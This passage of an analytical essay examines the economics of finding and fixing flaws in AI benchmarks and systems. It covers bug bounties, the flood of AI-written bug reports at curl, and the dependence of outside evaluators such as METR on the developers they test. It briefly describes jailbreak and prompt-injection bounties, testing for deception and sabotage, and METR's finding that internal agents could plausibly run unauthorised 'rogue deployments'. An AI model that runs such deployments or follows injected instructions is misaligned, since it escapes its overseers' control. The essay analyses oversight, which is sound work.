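In another of Anton and Yao's models, the seller gains bargaining power by threatening to tell a second buyer if the first refuses to pay. The second buyer of an evaluation flaw could easily be a developer who wants to exploit it. Developers A and B each stood to gain $2 million by using theirs, while the maintainers, often academics, might earn nothing from the repair. A finder who cared only about money would therefore approach the developer first, and one who pressured the maintainers by threatening to tell a developer would look like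 an extortionist.

A buyer's reputation can help only if sellers know how the buyer treated earlier sellers, as the traders in Kondo and Papanikolaou's model do. Flaw reports usually go through private channels, so the next finder may never hear that the last one went unpaid. Organizations that offer bug bounties try to solve this problem by publishing the terms before anyone reports a flaw.

### No settlement date

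The Bund trader could count on a delivery date, but there is no date by which a wrong benchmark score must be corrected. Customers gradually find out whether a model suits them, but not what it should have scored on a test two years earlier. A finder who can prove the error today may persuade people, but one who only strongly suspects it cannot simply hold a position and wait for the error to come out.

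Meanwhile the benchmark may go out of use. Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, appeared in July 2025, when the best model scored about 5%. Epoch AI released its corrected version in June 2026. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the best models. This was about 14 months after the tier first appeared and only about three months after the corrected version was released.

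A short life like this makes repairs hard to justify. Their net value can be written as:

net value = v × (T − d) − c

Here v is what accurate scores are worth per month to everyone who relies on them, T is the number of months before the benchmark becomes obsolete, d is the number of months the repair takes, and c is its cost. In an invented example, accurate scores are worth $10,000 a month, and a repair takes three months and costs $60,000. If the benchmark has two years left, the repair produces $150,000 more than it costs. With six months left, it loses $30,000. This repair is worthwhile only if the benchmark will last more than nine months, and even then the person who pays for it may receive none of the value.

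The formula leaves out some benefits of a late repair. If many answers in a key are wrong, even a perfect model gets a mediocre score, and hard problems seem to remain. Epoch AI could recognise that models had solved nearly all of Tier 4 partly because it had corrected the problems first. Old scores also continue to shape how people see models, even though benchmarks stagnate once interest in them fades, as Wohnig and colleagues observe.

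### Legal risk and the work of reporting

The finder's legal risk depends on the flaw. Anyone who spots a wrong answer in a public benchmark can say so without permission. But testing a closed model requires an account, and the finder may have to break the terms of service to show the problem. The company can then close the account, which may end the research, or threaten to sue. Testing a live leaderboard by casting false votes would damage the ranking, which is one reason to study such attacks on old data.

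Some tests carry a risk of criminal liability. A researcher who saves child sexual abuse material as evidence that a model produces it may be committing a crime, whatever their intent. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 channels for reporting flaws and incidents in AI systems and found that only one gave guidance on such material.

In 2024, Longpre and other researchers called on developers to offer a safe harbor to people who test a system in good faith. The legal part would protect them from lawsuits, and the technical part would protect their accounts from bans. Legal protection alone isn't enough, because researchers who lose access to the model can't finish the work.

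Developers have since built up channels for receiving reports, but a channel doesn't protect researchers from the company that receives the report unless its terms include a safe harbor. The 2026 comparison covers one channel from Anthropic, one from Google and two from OpenAI. Of these four, only Anthropic's accepts anonymous reports, though two of the eight channels run by other organisations also do. Google's programme for security reports accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack that the company defines.

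Reporting also takes work. One form in the comparison has 53 fields and another has seven. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed. Recipients do not share reports with other companies by default, so someone who finds a flaw that affects several developers has to report it to each one. FLARE-AI, which the researchers built in response, turns one form into a standard report that the finder can send to several organisations at once. This makes reporting easier, but the finder still earns nothing from it.

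These channels are for flaws in AI systems, such as failures of a model's safeguards. A flaw in a benchmark may also concern several parties, including its maintainers, developers who quote its scores and sites that rank models with it, so the finder has to work out whom to tell.

### What finders earn

People do find flaws, so they must gain something from it, and academics gain publications. Both studies of vote rigging appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading venue in the field. According to Castle, the researchers who simulated the thousand-vote attack then worked with Arena's team on defences such as login requirements and limits on how fast people can vote. In that case, ordinary academic rewards supported both finding the flaw and part of the work of fixing it.

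Companies such as Cursor and Datacurve get publicity among the right customers when they audit a famous programming benchmark. An individual who publishes a good audit gains a reputation, which presumably helps in finding a job. Exposing a flaw can also lead to a public argument, like the one Singh and colleagues had with Arena.

These rewards favour some discoveries over others. A paper needs something new, so the first demonstration that votes can change a ranking is worth publishing, but the tenth audit using the same method probably isn't. Correcting a single benchmark question doesn't earn a conference paper either. A flaw in a famous benchmark brings more attention than one in an obscure test, even if a hospital or a government office relies on the obscure one. And a researcher can get full credit for publishing a flaw whether or not anyone repairs it.

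Wohnig and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers get less credit for curating and documenting datasets than for building models. Wohnig's group has an interest in saying so, because it is promoting its own community-run testing platform, PeerBench, but the observation is consistent with Stanford HAI's report that benchmark developers are reluctant to commit to continuous improvement. Publications and reputation seem to be enough to motivate people to find flaws regularly in well-known benchmarks, but they are much less likely to motivate routine checking or repairs.

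### A simpler explanation

Benchmarks may go unrepaired simply because they are a public good, in which case none of this financial theory is needed. Suppose a benchmark misleads 50 companies, each of which loses $5,000 a year as a result, and a repair would cost $50,000. The repair would save them $250,000 in total in the first year. But a company that paid for it alone would spend $50,000 to save itself $5,000 a year, so each waits for another to pay.

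This explanation does not depend on secret information, legal threats or the lack of a way to bet against a flawed benchmark. It also accounts for some exceptions. A user whose own losses are large enough will pay for the work, as OpenAI did when it audited SWE-bench Verified. But a large user only needs to protect itself, so once OpenAI knew how bad the benchmark was, it could switch to another test and leave the repair to others.

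The owner of a private benchmark can charge for access to help fund it. Wohnig and colleagues object that such benchmarks still depend on the owner's discretion and on continued funding, and that outsiders have to trust the owner's choice of questions.

The two explanations predict different failures. If flaws persist mainly because finders cannot profit, few people will search, and many flaws will stay undiscovered or unreported. If they persist mainly because nobody wants to pay for upkeep, people will know about the flaws and leave them in place.

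There is evidence for both explanations. The number of flaws that BenchJack listed suggests that hardly anyone had been looking systematically, and the errors in FrontierMath's private problems lasted until Epoch AI's own update. But OpenAI and Anthropic reported scores on SWE-Bench Pro although they knew about the memorisation. The case for the public-good explanation looks stronger partly because researchers can count only the flaws that people know about.

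A fairer test would compare how long a flaw exists before anyone reports it with how long it then takes to repair. The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified went unreported for up to 18 months and were never repaired, because OpenAI abandoned the benchmark. One case proves little, but it fits the view that the finder's problem first delays discovery and the public-good problem then delays repair.

Automated auditing makes flaws easier to find, so they should stay hidden for less time. But most of the first repairs that Wang and colleagues tried left the benchmarks easy to exploit. If that pattern holds, rewarding only the people who find flaws will mainly produce a longer list of known flaws, and maintainers will need money to fix them.

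## How bug bounties turn a flaw into a payment, and where they fail

In a bug bounty, an organisation announces in advance what it will pay people who report flaws. Software companies have used bounties for security bugs for years, and several AI developers now pay for reports of certain failures in their models. But most bounties pay only for finding the flaw. Somebody still has to check every report and fix the real flaws, and in 2026 that work overwhelmed several programmes.

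### From discovery to repair

Anthropic's public security bounty pays for flaws in the company's software. It runs on HackerOne, a firm that manages bounties for many clients. A hunter first has to check that the flaw is eligible, and the rules Anthropic posted in May 2026 exclude jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give answers that its safeguards should block. Anyone can email a jailbreak to the company, but this bounty does not pay for it.

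The hunter then submits a working demonstration and steps to reproduce the flaw. Anthropic promises to acknowledge the report within three business days. During triage, the company decides whether the flaw is real. If two hunters report the same flaw, only the first gets a reward, and several flaws with one underlying cause earn a single reward. Because outsiders cannot see which reports are already in the queue, a hunter can do good work and earn nothing.

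These rules ease the problem Arrow described but do not remove it. Hunters have to reveal the flaw first, since the rules forbid them to demand payment as a condition of disclosure. Anthropic alone judges whether the flaw exists, and hunters must keep it secret until the company gives written confirmation. In return, Anthropic promises not to sue hunters who follow the rules and lets them report similar flaws to other companies.

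A hunter could at least publish a hash (a string of characters calculated from the full report) to prove when they found a flaw. Anthropic (2026) does this before revealing bugs it finds in other organisations' software. Once the report is public, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the report has not changed. But the hash doesn't show how serious the flaw is, so a buyer still has to read the report.

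The last step is repairing the flaw, and the bounty hunter has little control over it. Anthropic promises to act promptly on confirmed flaws, as far as it can, but sets no deadline.

### When hunting pays

A hunter who cares only about money should do the work if:

pR > c

Looking for a flaw is financially worthwhile if the reward, multiplied by the chance that the programme accepts the report, exceeds the cost of the work, including time spent on ideas that fail. Suppose a bounty pays $25,000, and a specialist would spend 40 hours on it at $100 an hour. The cost is $4,000, so the work is worthwhile if the chance of a reward is above 16%. If a rival will report the same flaw first half the time, the specialist's chance of finding it must be above 32%.

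Anthropic's bounties for universal jailbreaks show how much work a reward can attract. A universal jailbreak is a single input method that defeats a model's safeguards across many forbidden requests. In August 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for a new one that worked against safeguards the company had not yet released. Anthropic later reported that 183 active participants had spent more than 3,000 hours on the test, so a single full reward would have come to less than $5 per hour worked.

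HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes an open challenge that Anthropic held in February 2025. Over eight days, 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with a protected model. They had to get it to answer eight levels of questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level with different jailbreaks and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal one.

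Anthropic paid $55,000 to four teams, although the two advertised prizes totaled only $30,000. One team had a universal jailbreak, one had a nearly universal one, and two passed the levels with separate jailbreaks. Split evenly among all 339 participants, the money would come to about $162 each, or just over three hours' pay at $50 an hour. Participants averaged almost 900 exchanges, so money is very unlikely to have been the only attraction for most of them.

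### What a valid report costs the programme

The programme's cost for each valid finding is:

R + t/v

R is again the reward, t is the cost of checking one report, and v is the share of reports that are valid. If one report in five is valid, the programme has to check five, on average, to find a valid one. Suppose R is $1,000 and t is $200. A valid report then costs $1,400 if half of all reports are valid, and $5,000 if only one in twenty is, with $4,000 of that spent on checking.

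A programme can reduce its triage work by asking for better evidence, but this makes more work for the hunter. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations about reporting AI flaws, and found that people who report flaws wanted short forms, while those who receive the reports wanted more detail. To fix a flaw in Claude, for example, a developer needs to know which version the user had, whether they reached it through Anthropic's website or another company's product, and where they were. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box.

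The researchers' own form, FLARE-AI, has six required fields and shows further questions only when earlier answers make them relevant. Security researchers tested it by reporting real flaws they had found. The form could save recipients some follow-up questions, but even a well-completed form can describe a flaw that does not exist.

Of the 12 existing channels in the study, nine allowed public disclosure and eight had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that such policies were often unclear, which makes it harder for a hunter to judge whether reporting is worthwhile.

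### What AI developers pay for

OpenAI's launch announcement for its public Safety Bug Bounty, dated 25 March 2026, lists the failures the program covers. They include leaks of OpenAI's confidential information, ways around account bans, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions somewhere such as a web page and a user's AI agent follows them. Jailbreaks are outside the program's scope. OpenAI may still reward reports of other flaws that lead directly to harm if the reports include practical steps for fixing them.

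A prompt injection has to work at least half the time to qualify for OpenAI's bounty. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that an attack can do serious damage even if it works only once. An attack that succeeds 5% of the time would still hijack about 50 agents if 1,000 of them read the page. However, the rule makes reports much quicker to check. If an attack has a 50% success rate, a reviewer who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once. At a 5% success rate, the reviewer would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance. OpenAI could instead ask hunters to supply records of many attempts, which would shift much of this work to them.

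OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks through a separate private programme. On 9 July 2026, it raised the reward for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards from $25,000 to $50,000. For the specialist with $4,000 of costs, this lowers the chance of success needed to break even from 16% to 8%. Hunters have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They must defeat a challenge that OpenAI defines in advance, which leaves less room for dispute about what counts.

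Anthropic has also raised its rewards. In May 2025, it offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased system, and kept the programme invite-only so that it could answer submissions quickly (Anthropic, 2025). By mid-2026 the maximum was $35,000, according to the forum post.

Google's AI bounty covers hijacked agents, leaks of sensitive data and theft of models, among other things. It excludes hallucinations and jailbreaks that only make a model produce forbidden content, which Google handles through other channels.

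| Programme | What it pays for | Maximum reward | How to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of company information, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | Public programme |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks of biology safeguards | $50,000 | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic jailbreak bounty | New universal jailbreaks, tested with biology questions | $35,000 | By application or invitation, with a non-disclosure agreement |
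| Google AI bounty | Hijacked agents, data leaks, model theft | $20,000 | Public programme |

Other developers offered less. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared seven companies and found no such bounty at DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI. Meta limited its rewards to privacy and security flaws.

None of the AI bounties in the table pays for showing that a published benchmark score is wrong, even if a developer's reported 77 should have been 62. The bounty on Humanity's Last Exam covered errors in the benchmark, but it has closed.

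### Six rewards from OpenAI

The forum post also criticises OpenAI for paying so little. It reports that the Safety Bug Bounty had rewarded only six flaws since it began, and that the average reward was $250. That average covers only the latest three months. Since $250 is also the minimum reward, every payment in those months must have been $250.

Earlier rewards were larger. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* reported two rewards averaging $500 within days of the launch. If the other four were $250 each, OpenAI had paid $2,000 in total, or about $333 per flaw.

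The post dates the programme to July 2025, but OpenAI announced its public launch in March 2026. Unless there was an earlier private phase, the six rewards came within about three or four months, not a year. The post must have appeared before 9 July, because it gives the old $25,000 figure for the biology bounty.

The corrected figures are still low. OpenAI's older Security Bug Bounty had rewarded 417 flaws by the time of Quinn's article. The average reward over the previous three months was $590.95, and the maximum was $100,000. The post's author thinks the likeliest explanation for the six rewards is that OpenAI's products were already fairly robust. It is also possible that too few people looked, or that OpenAI rejected reports that deserved a reward. OpenAI does not publish its decisions, so outsiders cannot tell.

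The rewards were small enough that too few specialists may have looked. Someone whose time is worth $100 an hour loses money on a $250 reward after two and a half hours, even if acceptance is certain. A bounty that few people claim is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe, unless the company also shows how hard people tried. Anthropic's jailbreak tests are more informative in this respect, because the company and HackerOne published the number of participants and some measure of their effort.

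### How AI-written reports changed the economics at curl

The best-documented case of a bounty failing involves curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet. It has perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has described its troubles in *The pressure* and other posts on his blog.

curl started its bounty in 2019. By early 2024 it had received 415 reports and confirmed 64 of them as security flaws, or about 15%. Another 77 described ordinary bugs. Most of the rest were easy to reject.

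AI made false reports harder to recognise. In December 2023 Stenberg received a well-written report of a memory error, with a proposed fix. He read the code three times in 19 minutes and found nothing wrong. He asked the sender several questions, got invented answers, and closed the report that afternoon. A crude report would have taken him much less time, so AI increased the time needed to check a report, t, before it reduced the share of valid ones, v.

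In 2025, fewer than 5% of the reports to curl were valid, down from more than 15% in earlier years. Assuming each report takes four hours to check, the time curl's maintainers spent on triage for each real flaw rose from at most 27 hours to at least 80.

The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund supported by software companies, had paid curl's rewards for years, while curl's team did the triage. Over its lifetime the bounty paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, or about $1,150 each. At an illustrative $60 an hour, 80 hours of triage costs $4,800, about four times the average reward. The fund could have kept paying rewards at that rate, but the people reading the reports were becoming exhausted.

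Cutting the reward moderately would probably have made this worse. Suppose one person spends $1 of effort on an AI-written report with a 1% chance of earning $1,000, and a specialist spends $600 of effort on a careful report with an 80% chance. If the reward falls to $700, the specialist expects to earn $560 and stops. The other person still expects $7 for $1 of effort and continues until the reward falls below $100. Shleifer and Vishny's lucky imitators had the same advantage because their alternatives were worth less, and imitation now takes much less effort with AI.

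curl ended all payments on 31 January 2026. Stenberg had considered charging people to submit a report, but thought that collecting and refunding small sums internationally would create more work and deter some honest reporters.

### What happened when the money stopped

The number of reports fell at first. From March it rose to about twice the 2025 rate, but now the reports were good. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), another of Stenberg's posts, puts the share of reports confirmed as flaws at 15–16%, as high as before the flood. Nearly all the reporters used AI. The table assumes four hours per report in every period.

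| Period | Payment | Reports | Share confirmed as security flaws | Hours of triage per confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | Fewer than half the 2025 rate | Over 15% | Under 27 |
| 2025 | Yes | More than double the earlier rate | Under 5% | Over 80 |
| March and April 2026 | No | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% | 25–27 |

This looks like strong evidence that money had attracted the bad reports. But that same March, submissions to Bugcrowd, another company that runs bounties for clients, more than quadrupled over three weeks, and most were false or of poor quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. People with worthless reports may have stopped sending them only to the project that no longer paid.

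The role of payment is uncertain, however, because curl also changed its reporting system twice, moving to GitHub in February and back to HackerOne on 1 March, and AI tools were getting better at finding real bugs. HackerOne's data showed that other open-source projects with paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, received no comparable flood of reports while curl was struggling. Payment alone does not explain why curl suffered more than they did, and Stenberg says he does not know the reason.

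The later reports show that a well-known project can attract skilled work without paying for it. Some people want credit for finding a flaw in famous software, and each confirmed flaw receives a public identification number, called a CVE, that the finder can point to. When curl refused one reporter a CVE for a minor bug, the reporter appealed to MITRE, which contacted curl three times between February and June before upholding the refusal.

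Companies that sell AI tools have their own reasons to look for bugs, including publicity. By May 2026, scans with tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months. The companies would get much less publicity from finding bugs in a little-known project.

### More real flaws than people to fix them

The improvement in quality did not reduce the total work. In April, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, wrote that a report was arriving every 20 hours on average. At four hours each, triage alone would take about 34 hours a week. If a flaw is real, someone must then fix it, find out when it first appeared, and write an advisory telling users what to do. The formula R + t/v does not include this later work.

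Stenberg worked about 50 hours a week, and in May he wrote that he was working more than ever. He asked companies that depended on curl to help pay for more developers. The project then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July but promised to keep serving customers with paid support contracts, which gave worried companies a reason to buy one. Stenberg (2026) says in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* and the posts below it that none did. He also notes that Apple has included curl in its computers since 2001 but has never sponsored it.

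The month off restored the maintainers' energy but did not solve the problem. The October release fixed 22 security flaws. One of them, which an Anthropic employee had found with the company's new scanning service, was serious enough for curl to bring the release forward. From 26 October, curl required people to report less serious flaws in public, where anyone could help assess and fix them. *Scrutinize our assessments* and earlier posts on the blog acknowledge that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them.

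In early November, Anthropic's service sent curl another 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one batch. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five as security flaws and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs, and the last described the problem in reverse, so its proposed fix would have introduced the flaw it warned about. The confirmed share was as low as 11% partly because curl had become stricter about what counts as a security flaw, but 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing.

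Many reports proposed fixes. A few of these were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg described the batch. In April he thought curl might publish nearly 50 vulnerabilities during the year, but by November it had confirmed 81.

In its wider search for bugs in open-source software, Anthropic tries to spare maintainers some of this work by having outside security firms check what Claude finds and reporting only the findings that pass. This moves much of the triage work from the recipient to the finder. Duplicates still got through, and in November Anthropic lowered its published count of reported findings after discovering many. It also considers a project's existing workload when deciding whom to contact, because someone still has to fix the bugs after the reports are checked.

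### Other programmes limit or stop reports

The Internet Bug Bounty paused new submissions in 2026. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that the program had paid more than $1.5 million since 2012. About 80% of the money rewarded discoveries and 20% supported repairs. HackerOne explained the pause by saying that AI had changed the balance between finding flaws and the capacity to fix them. Nextcloud, a software company, paused its own bounty in April because of low-quality bug reports.

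In June, Apple capped the number of new reports a researcher could have open and added a 30-day waiting period, though researchers can ask for a higher limit. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*, the seven-person security company Bynario reported eight vulnerabilities to Apple in 2025, one of which Apple patched, and five more bugs in 2026 before Apple blocked further submissions.

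Bynario used ChatGPT to find more than 50 bugs in Apple's Mac software in three weeks, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). An attacker could potentially combine some of them to take full control of a Mac. Apple contacted Bynario after the Financial Times asked about the case. A fixed cap on submissions limits reports of real bugs as much as invented ones, so its effect depends on how quickly Apple raises the limit for people with a good record.

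Hale (2026) reported in July, in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, that GitHub had split its bug bounty program into a public scheme and a private one. 9to5Mac describes these as tiers that separate verified researchers from everyone else. This protects reviewers' time, but a skilled newcomer has to earn a place before getting the same treatment as verified researchers.

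By March 2026, Google had seen a surge in AI-written bug reports for its open-source software (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Some described impossible attacks, while others identified real coding mistakes in places where they could do little harm. Google first asked for stronger proof in some cases, and it stopped paying for certain flaws in less important projects.

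These changes were not enough, and on 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty, saying that the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Google still accepts reports about the supply chain, the process by which software is built and distributed, and suggests that researchers try its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to the code. Someone who would once have been paid for reporting a bug may now have to help fix it to be paid.

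### Reports that a machine can check

Another of Apple's changes reduces the work of triage without limiting who can report. Apple uses markers called Target Flags. Capturing a particular flag proves how much control the hunter gained over the system, and Apple's software can check the flag automatically. *Evolution of Apple Security Bounty Program* quotes the company as saying that hunters learn their reward as soon as Apple validates the flag. Apple pays them in a later payment cycle, without waiting for a repair.

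Some evaluation flaws would suit this approach. If a hunter claims that an empty program can score 100% on a benchmark, the maintainers can run the program and check the score. They would still need to confirm that it follows the rules of the test, but a false claim would fail almost at once. An AI system could send them hundreds of such claims without taking up much of their time.

A reported error in an answer key is harder to check. If a hunter disputes the solution to a research-level mathematics problem, an expert may need hours to decide who is right, and a convincing false objection could take the longest. The audit of Terminal-Bench 2 and the Stanford researchers' searches both produced a high share of valid findings, but these were small projects whose organisers wanted accurate results and checked them before publishing. curl's experience suggests that the share could fall sharply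 if a benchmark offered money to anyone who reported a suspected error.

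## How testers' dependence on the companies they test limits what they report

A developer that does not want hundreds of reports from strangers can choose a few testers and give them access that the public never gets. It then has much less triage to do than curl did, because it knows who is sending the reports. But the testers depend on the developer, because if they upset it they may lose access to models that nobody else can provide. Bounty hunters can try another company's programme, but there are only a few leading AI developers.

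### Who tests, who pays and who sees the result

A commercial red-team firm looks for the kinds of harm its client chooses, and the client normally decides who else may read the report. The firm therefore can't easily use its best findings to win new clients, so it relies heavily on keeping its existing ones.

Entrants in a prize competition, such as Anthropic's jailbreak challenge of February 2025, have no contract to lose. They win by meeting a standard the sponsor announced beforehand. But the sponsor also chooses the target, so a competition is unlikely to expose a problem the sponsor did not think of.

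Nonprofit evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research often test models before release. OpenAI describes this work as open-ended, with outside teams using their own methods to judge a particular ability. For GPT-5, the subjects included deception, offensive hacking and long tasks without human help. The results often appear in a system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a new model. Most people will read about the evaluator's work there. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists one such assessment from July 2026, in which Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage and compared it with earlier models.

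Government institutes do not need fees from the companies they test, but they too need access to models before release. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI named the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers, and said that testers had received early versions of its o3 model.

The table describes typical arrangements, and individual contracts differ.

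| Tester | Who pays | Who controls publication | What brings the next job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial firm | The developer | Usually the developer | A satisfied client |
| Competition entrant | The sponsor, if the entrant wins | Usually the sponsor | Nothing is needed beyond entering again |
| Nonprofit evaluator | Mostly donors, sometimes clients | The evaluator, within the terms of its access | Donors' confidence and renewed access |
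| Government institute | Taxpayers | The institute, within the terms of its access | Political support and renewed access |

A developer has little reason to punish a tester for finding problems if the report stays private. A developer that wants to fix its model before release should prefer a tester that finds twelve serious flaws to one that finds two. The developer has more reason to punish the tester when the findings become public, or when a manager who wants to launch on time chooses the tester.

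### Where evaluators get their money

METR takes no money from AI companies. It lists donations from foundations and individuals, support from the UK's AI Security Institute, and a small contract with the European AI Office. But it accepts what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the developers' models. It needs these tokens for its tests and also uses them for research and engineering.

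METR has made its rules on donations stricter. In an earlier fundraising post, its founder, writing as elizabethbarnes, said METR was open to donations from AI company employees as long as they supplied less than half its funding and were not senior decision-makers. METR now refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. According to the earlier post, independence is expensive because METR needs people who understand the newest safety research, and the companies it assesses are trying to hire the same people.

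Donors have become more willing to fund METR. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for METR from a $38 million project with the research organisation RAND. As of August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Given these sums, losing any one donor would probably harm METR less than losing access to a leading developer's models.

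Epoch AI, the group behind FrontierMath, has a different mix of income. Its *Funders* page lists donations of $70,000 or more. Those with a stated amount total about $50 million since June 2022, and about 96% of that came from one foundation, Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI also works for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and has worked for Anthropic. It tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that it does not subsidise its clients, and considers whether it will have full editorial independence before accepting a project. It invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares.

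Only one grant on the list, for $70,000 in March 2025, was specifically for improving an existing benchmark. Epoch AI could also pay for such work from its general funds. It lists OpenAI as a client for a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data.

### Why the same result can please one backer and annoy another

In Shleifer and Vishny's model, investors judge a fund manager by recent returns because they cannot judge the trades. A donor who cannot judge an AI evaluation may likewise judge the tester by the number of findings, but a year without findings can mean either that the system is sound or that the tester is weak.

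An invented example shows how much the donor's assumptions matter. Suppose a donor thinks a tester is equally likely to be good or poor. Over a year, a good tester has an 80% chance of finding a serious flaw if there is one, and a poor tester has a 30% chance. The tester finds nothing that year.

If the donor is certain that there was a flaw, the probability that the tester is good falls from 50% to about 22%. It falls to about 41% if the donor thinks there was an even chance of a flaw, and stays at 50% if the donor knows that the system was sound. A good tester who examines a sound system can therefore lose funding because the donor wrongly assumed that the system was flawed. Testers who expect this have a reason to fill their reports with minor problems, especially if the donor cannot tell which problems matter.

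If a developer's last tester published ten serious flaws and a competitor's tester published two, the developer may decide to hire the competitor's tester. That could be the right choice if the first tester exaggerated, but the developer would have the same incentive to switch if every finding was correct. An evaluator that relies on donors for money and on developers for access can lose funding if it finds too little and lose access if it publishes too much.

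### A tester weighs publication against access

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a testing firm has found a serious flaw and its contract lets it publish. The firm expects three more jobs from the developer, each worth $200,000 after costs, so continued access is worth $600,000. A full report would bring in $100,000 of work from other clients but would raise the chance of losing the developer by 15 percentage points. A softened report, which mentions the flaw but leaves out the most embarrassing evidence, would bring in $60,000 and raise that chance by three points.

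The firm's expected gain is:

gain = G − qL

G is the value of the new work, q is the added chance of losing access, and L is the value of that access. The last column shows what happens if the firm expects only one more job from the developer.

| What the firm publishes | Expected gain if access is worth $600,000 | Expected gain if access is worth $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 |
| A softened report | $42,000 | $54,000 |
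| A full report | $10,000 | $70,000 |

With three jobs at stake, the firm does best with the softened report, next best with the full report, and worst with silence. It switches to the full report when access is worth less than about $333,000. A developer that wanted candid reports could also get the firm to switch, without paying any more, by committing in advance to two of the three jobs, so that the firm had only one to lose.

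A nonprofit could face a similar choice even if nobody there cared about money. Its staff may believe that next year's model will be much more dangerous than this year's, and that keeping their access will protect more people than reporting one more embarrassing detail now. Softening the report may be well-intentioned, but it still gives readers a less accurate account.

Economists have tested whether auditors report differently when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays them, most directly with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The evidence about AI evaluators comes mostly from what they say about themselves.

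### What METR left out

METR has been unusually frank about this pressure. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to stop.

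None of the companies had the right to approve the report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, some of which required a company's approval. But any company could leave the project without public notice until it approved the use of its private information, so readers would not know if a company other than the four known participants had left.

METR stands by its conclusions but writes that its need for good working relationships influenced both this exit option and smaller decisions. It objected to relatively few redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

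A careful researcher might leave out a weak, marginal claim anyway, so that omission is not very worrying by itself. The lack of comparisons between companies probably matters more. A customer choosing between two developers would want to know which one monitors its agents better, so a company that ranked last would have a commercial reason to improve. METR's report reduced that incentive by leaving out comparisons, in exchange for information that the companies might otherwise have withheld.

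### The terms Anthropic and OpenAI offered in late 2026

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team would receive access similar to that of employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them.

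Anthropic can require narrow redactions, limited to categories of sensitive information that it defined beforehand. But Anthropic also decides whether a passage falls into one of those categories, so it has the final say in a dispute over what to redact.

Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the condition on shares more clearly than the one on dependence. It takes no money from Anthropic, but it could not do this work if Anthropic withdrew the desks, computers and permissions it provides. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting company.

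In mid-November 2026 OpenAI announced its own agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four evaluators are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two develop tools for examining how AI models work. Each evaluator has an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

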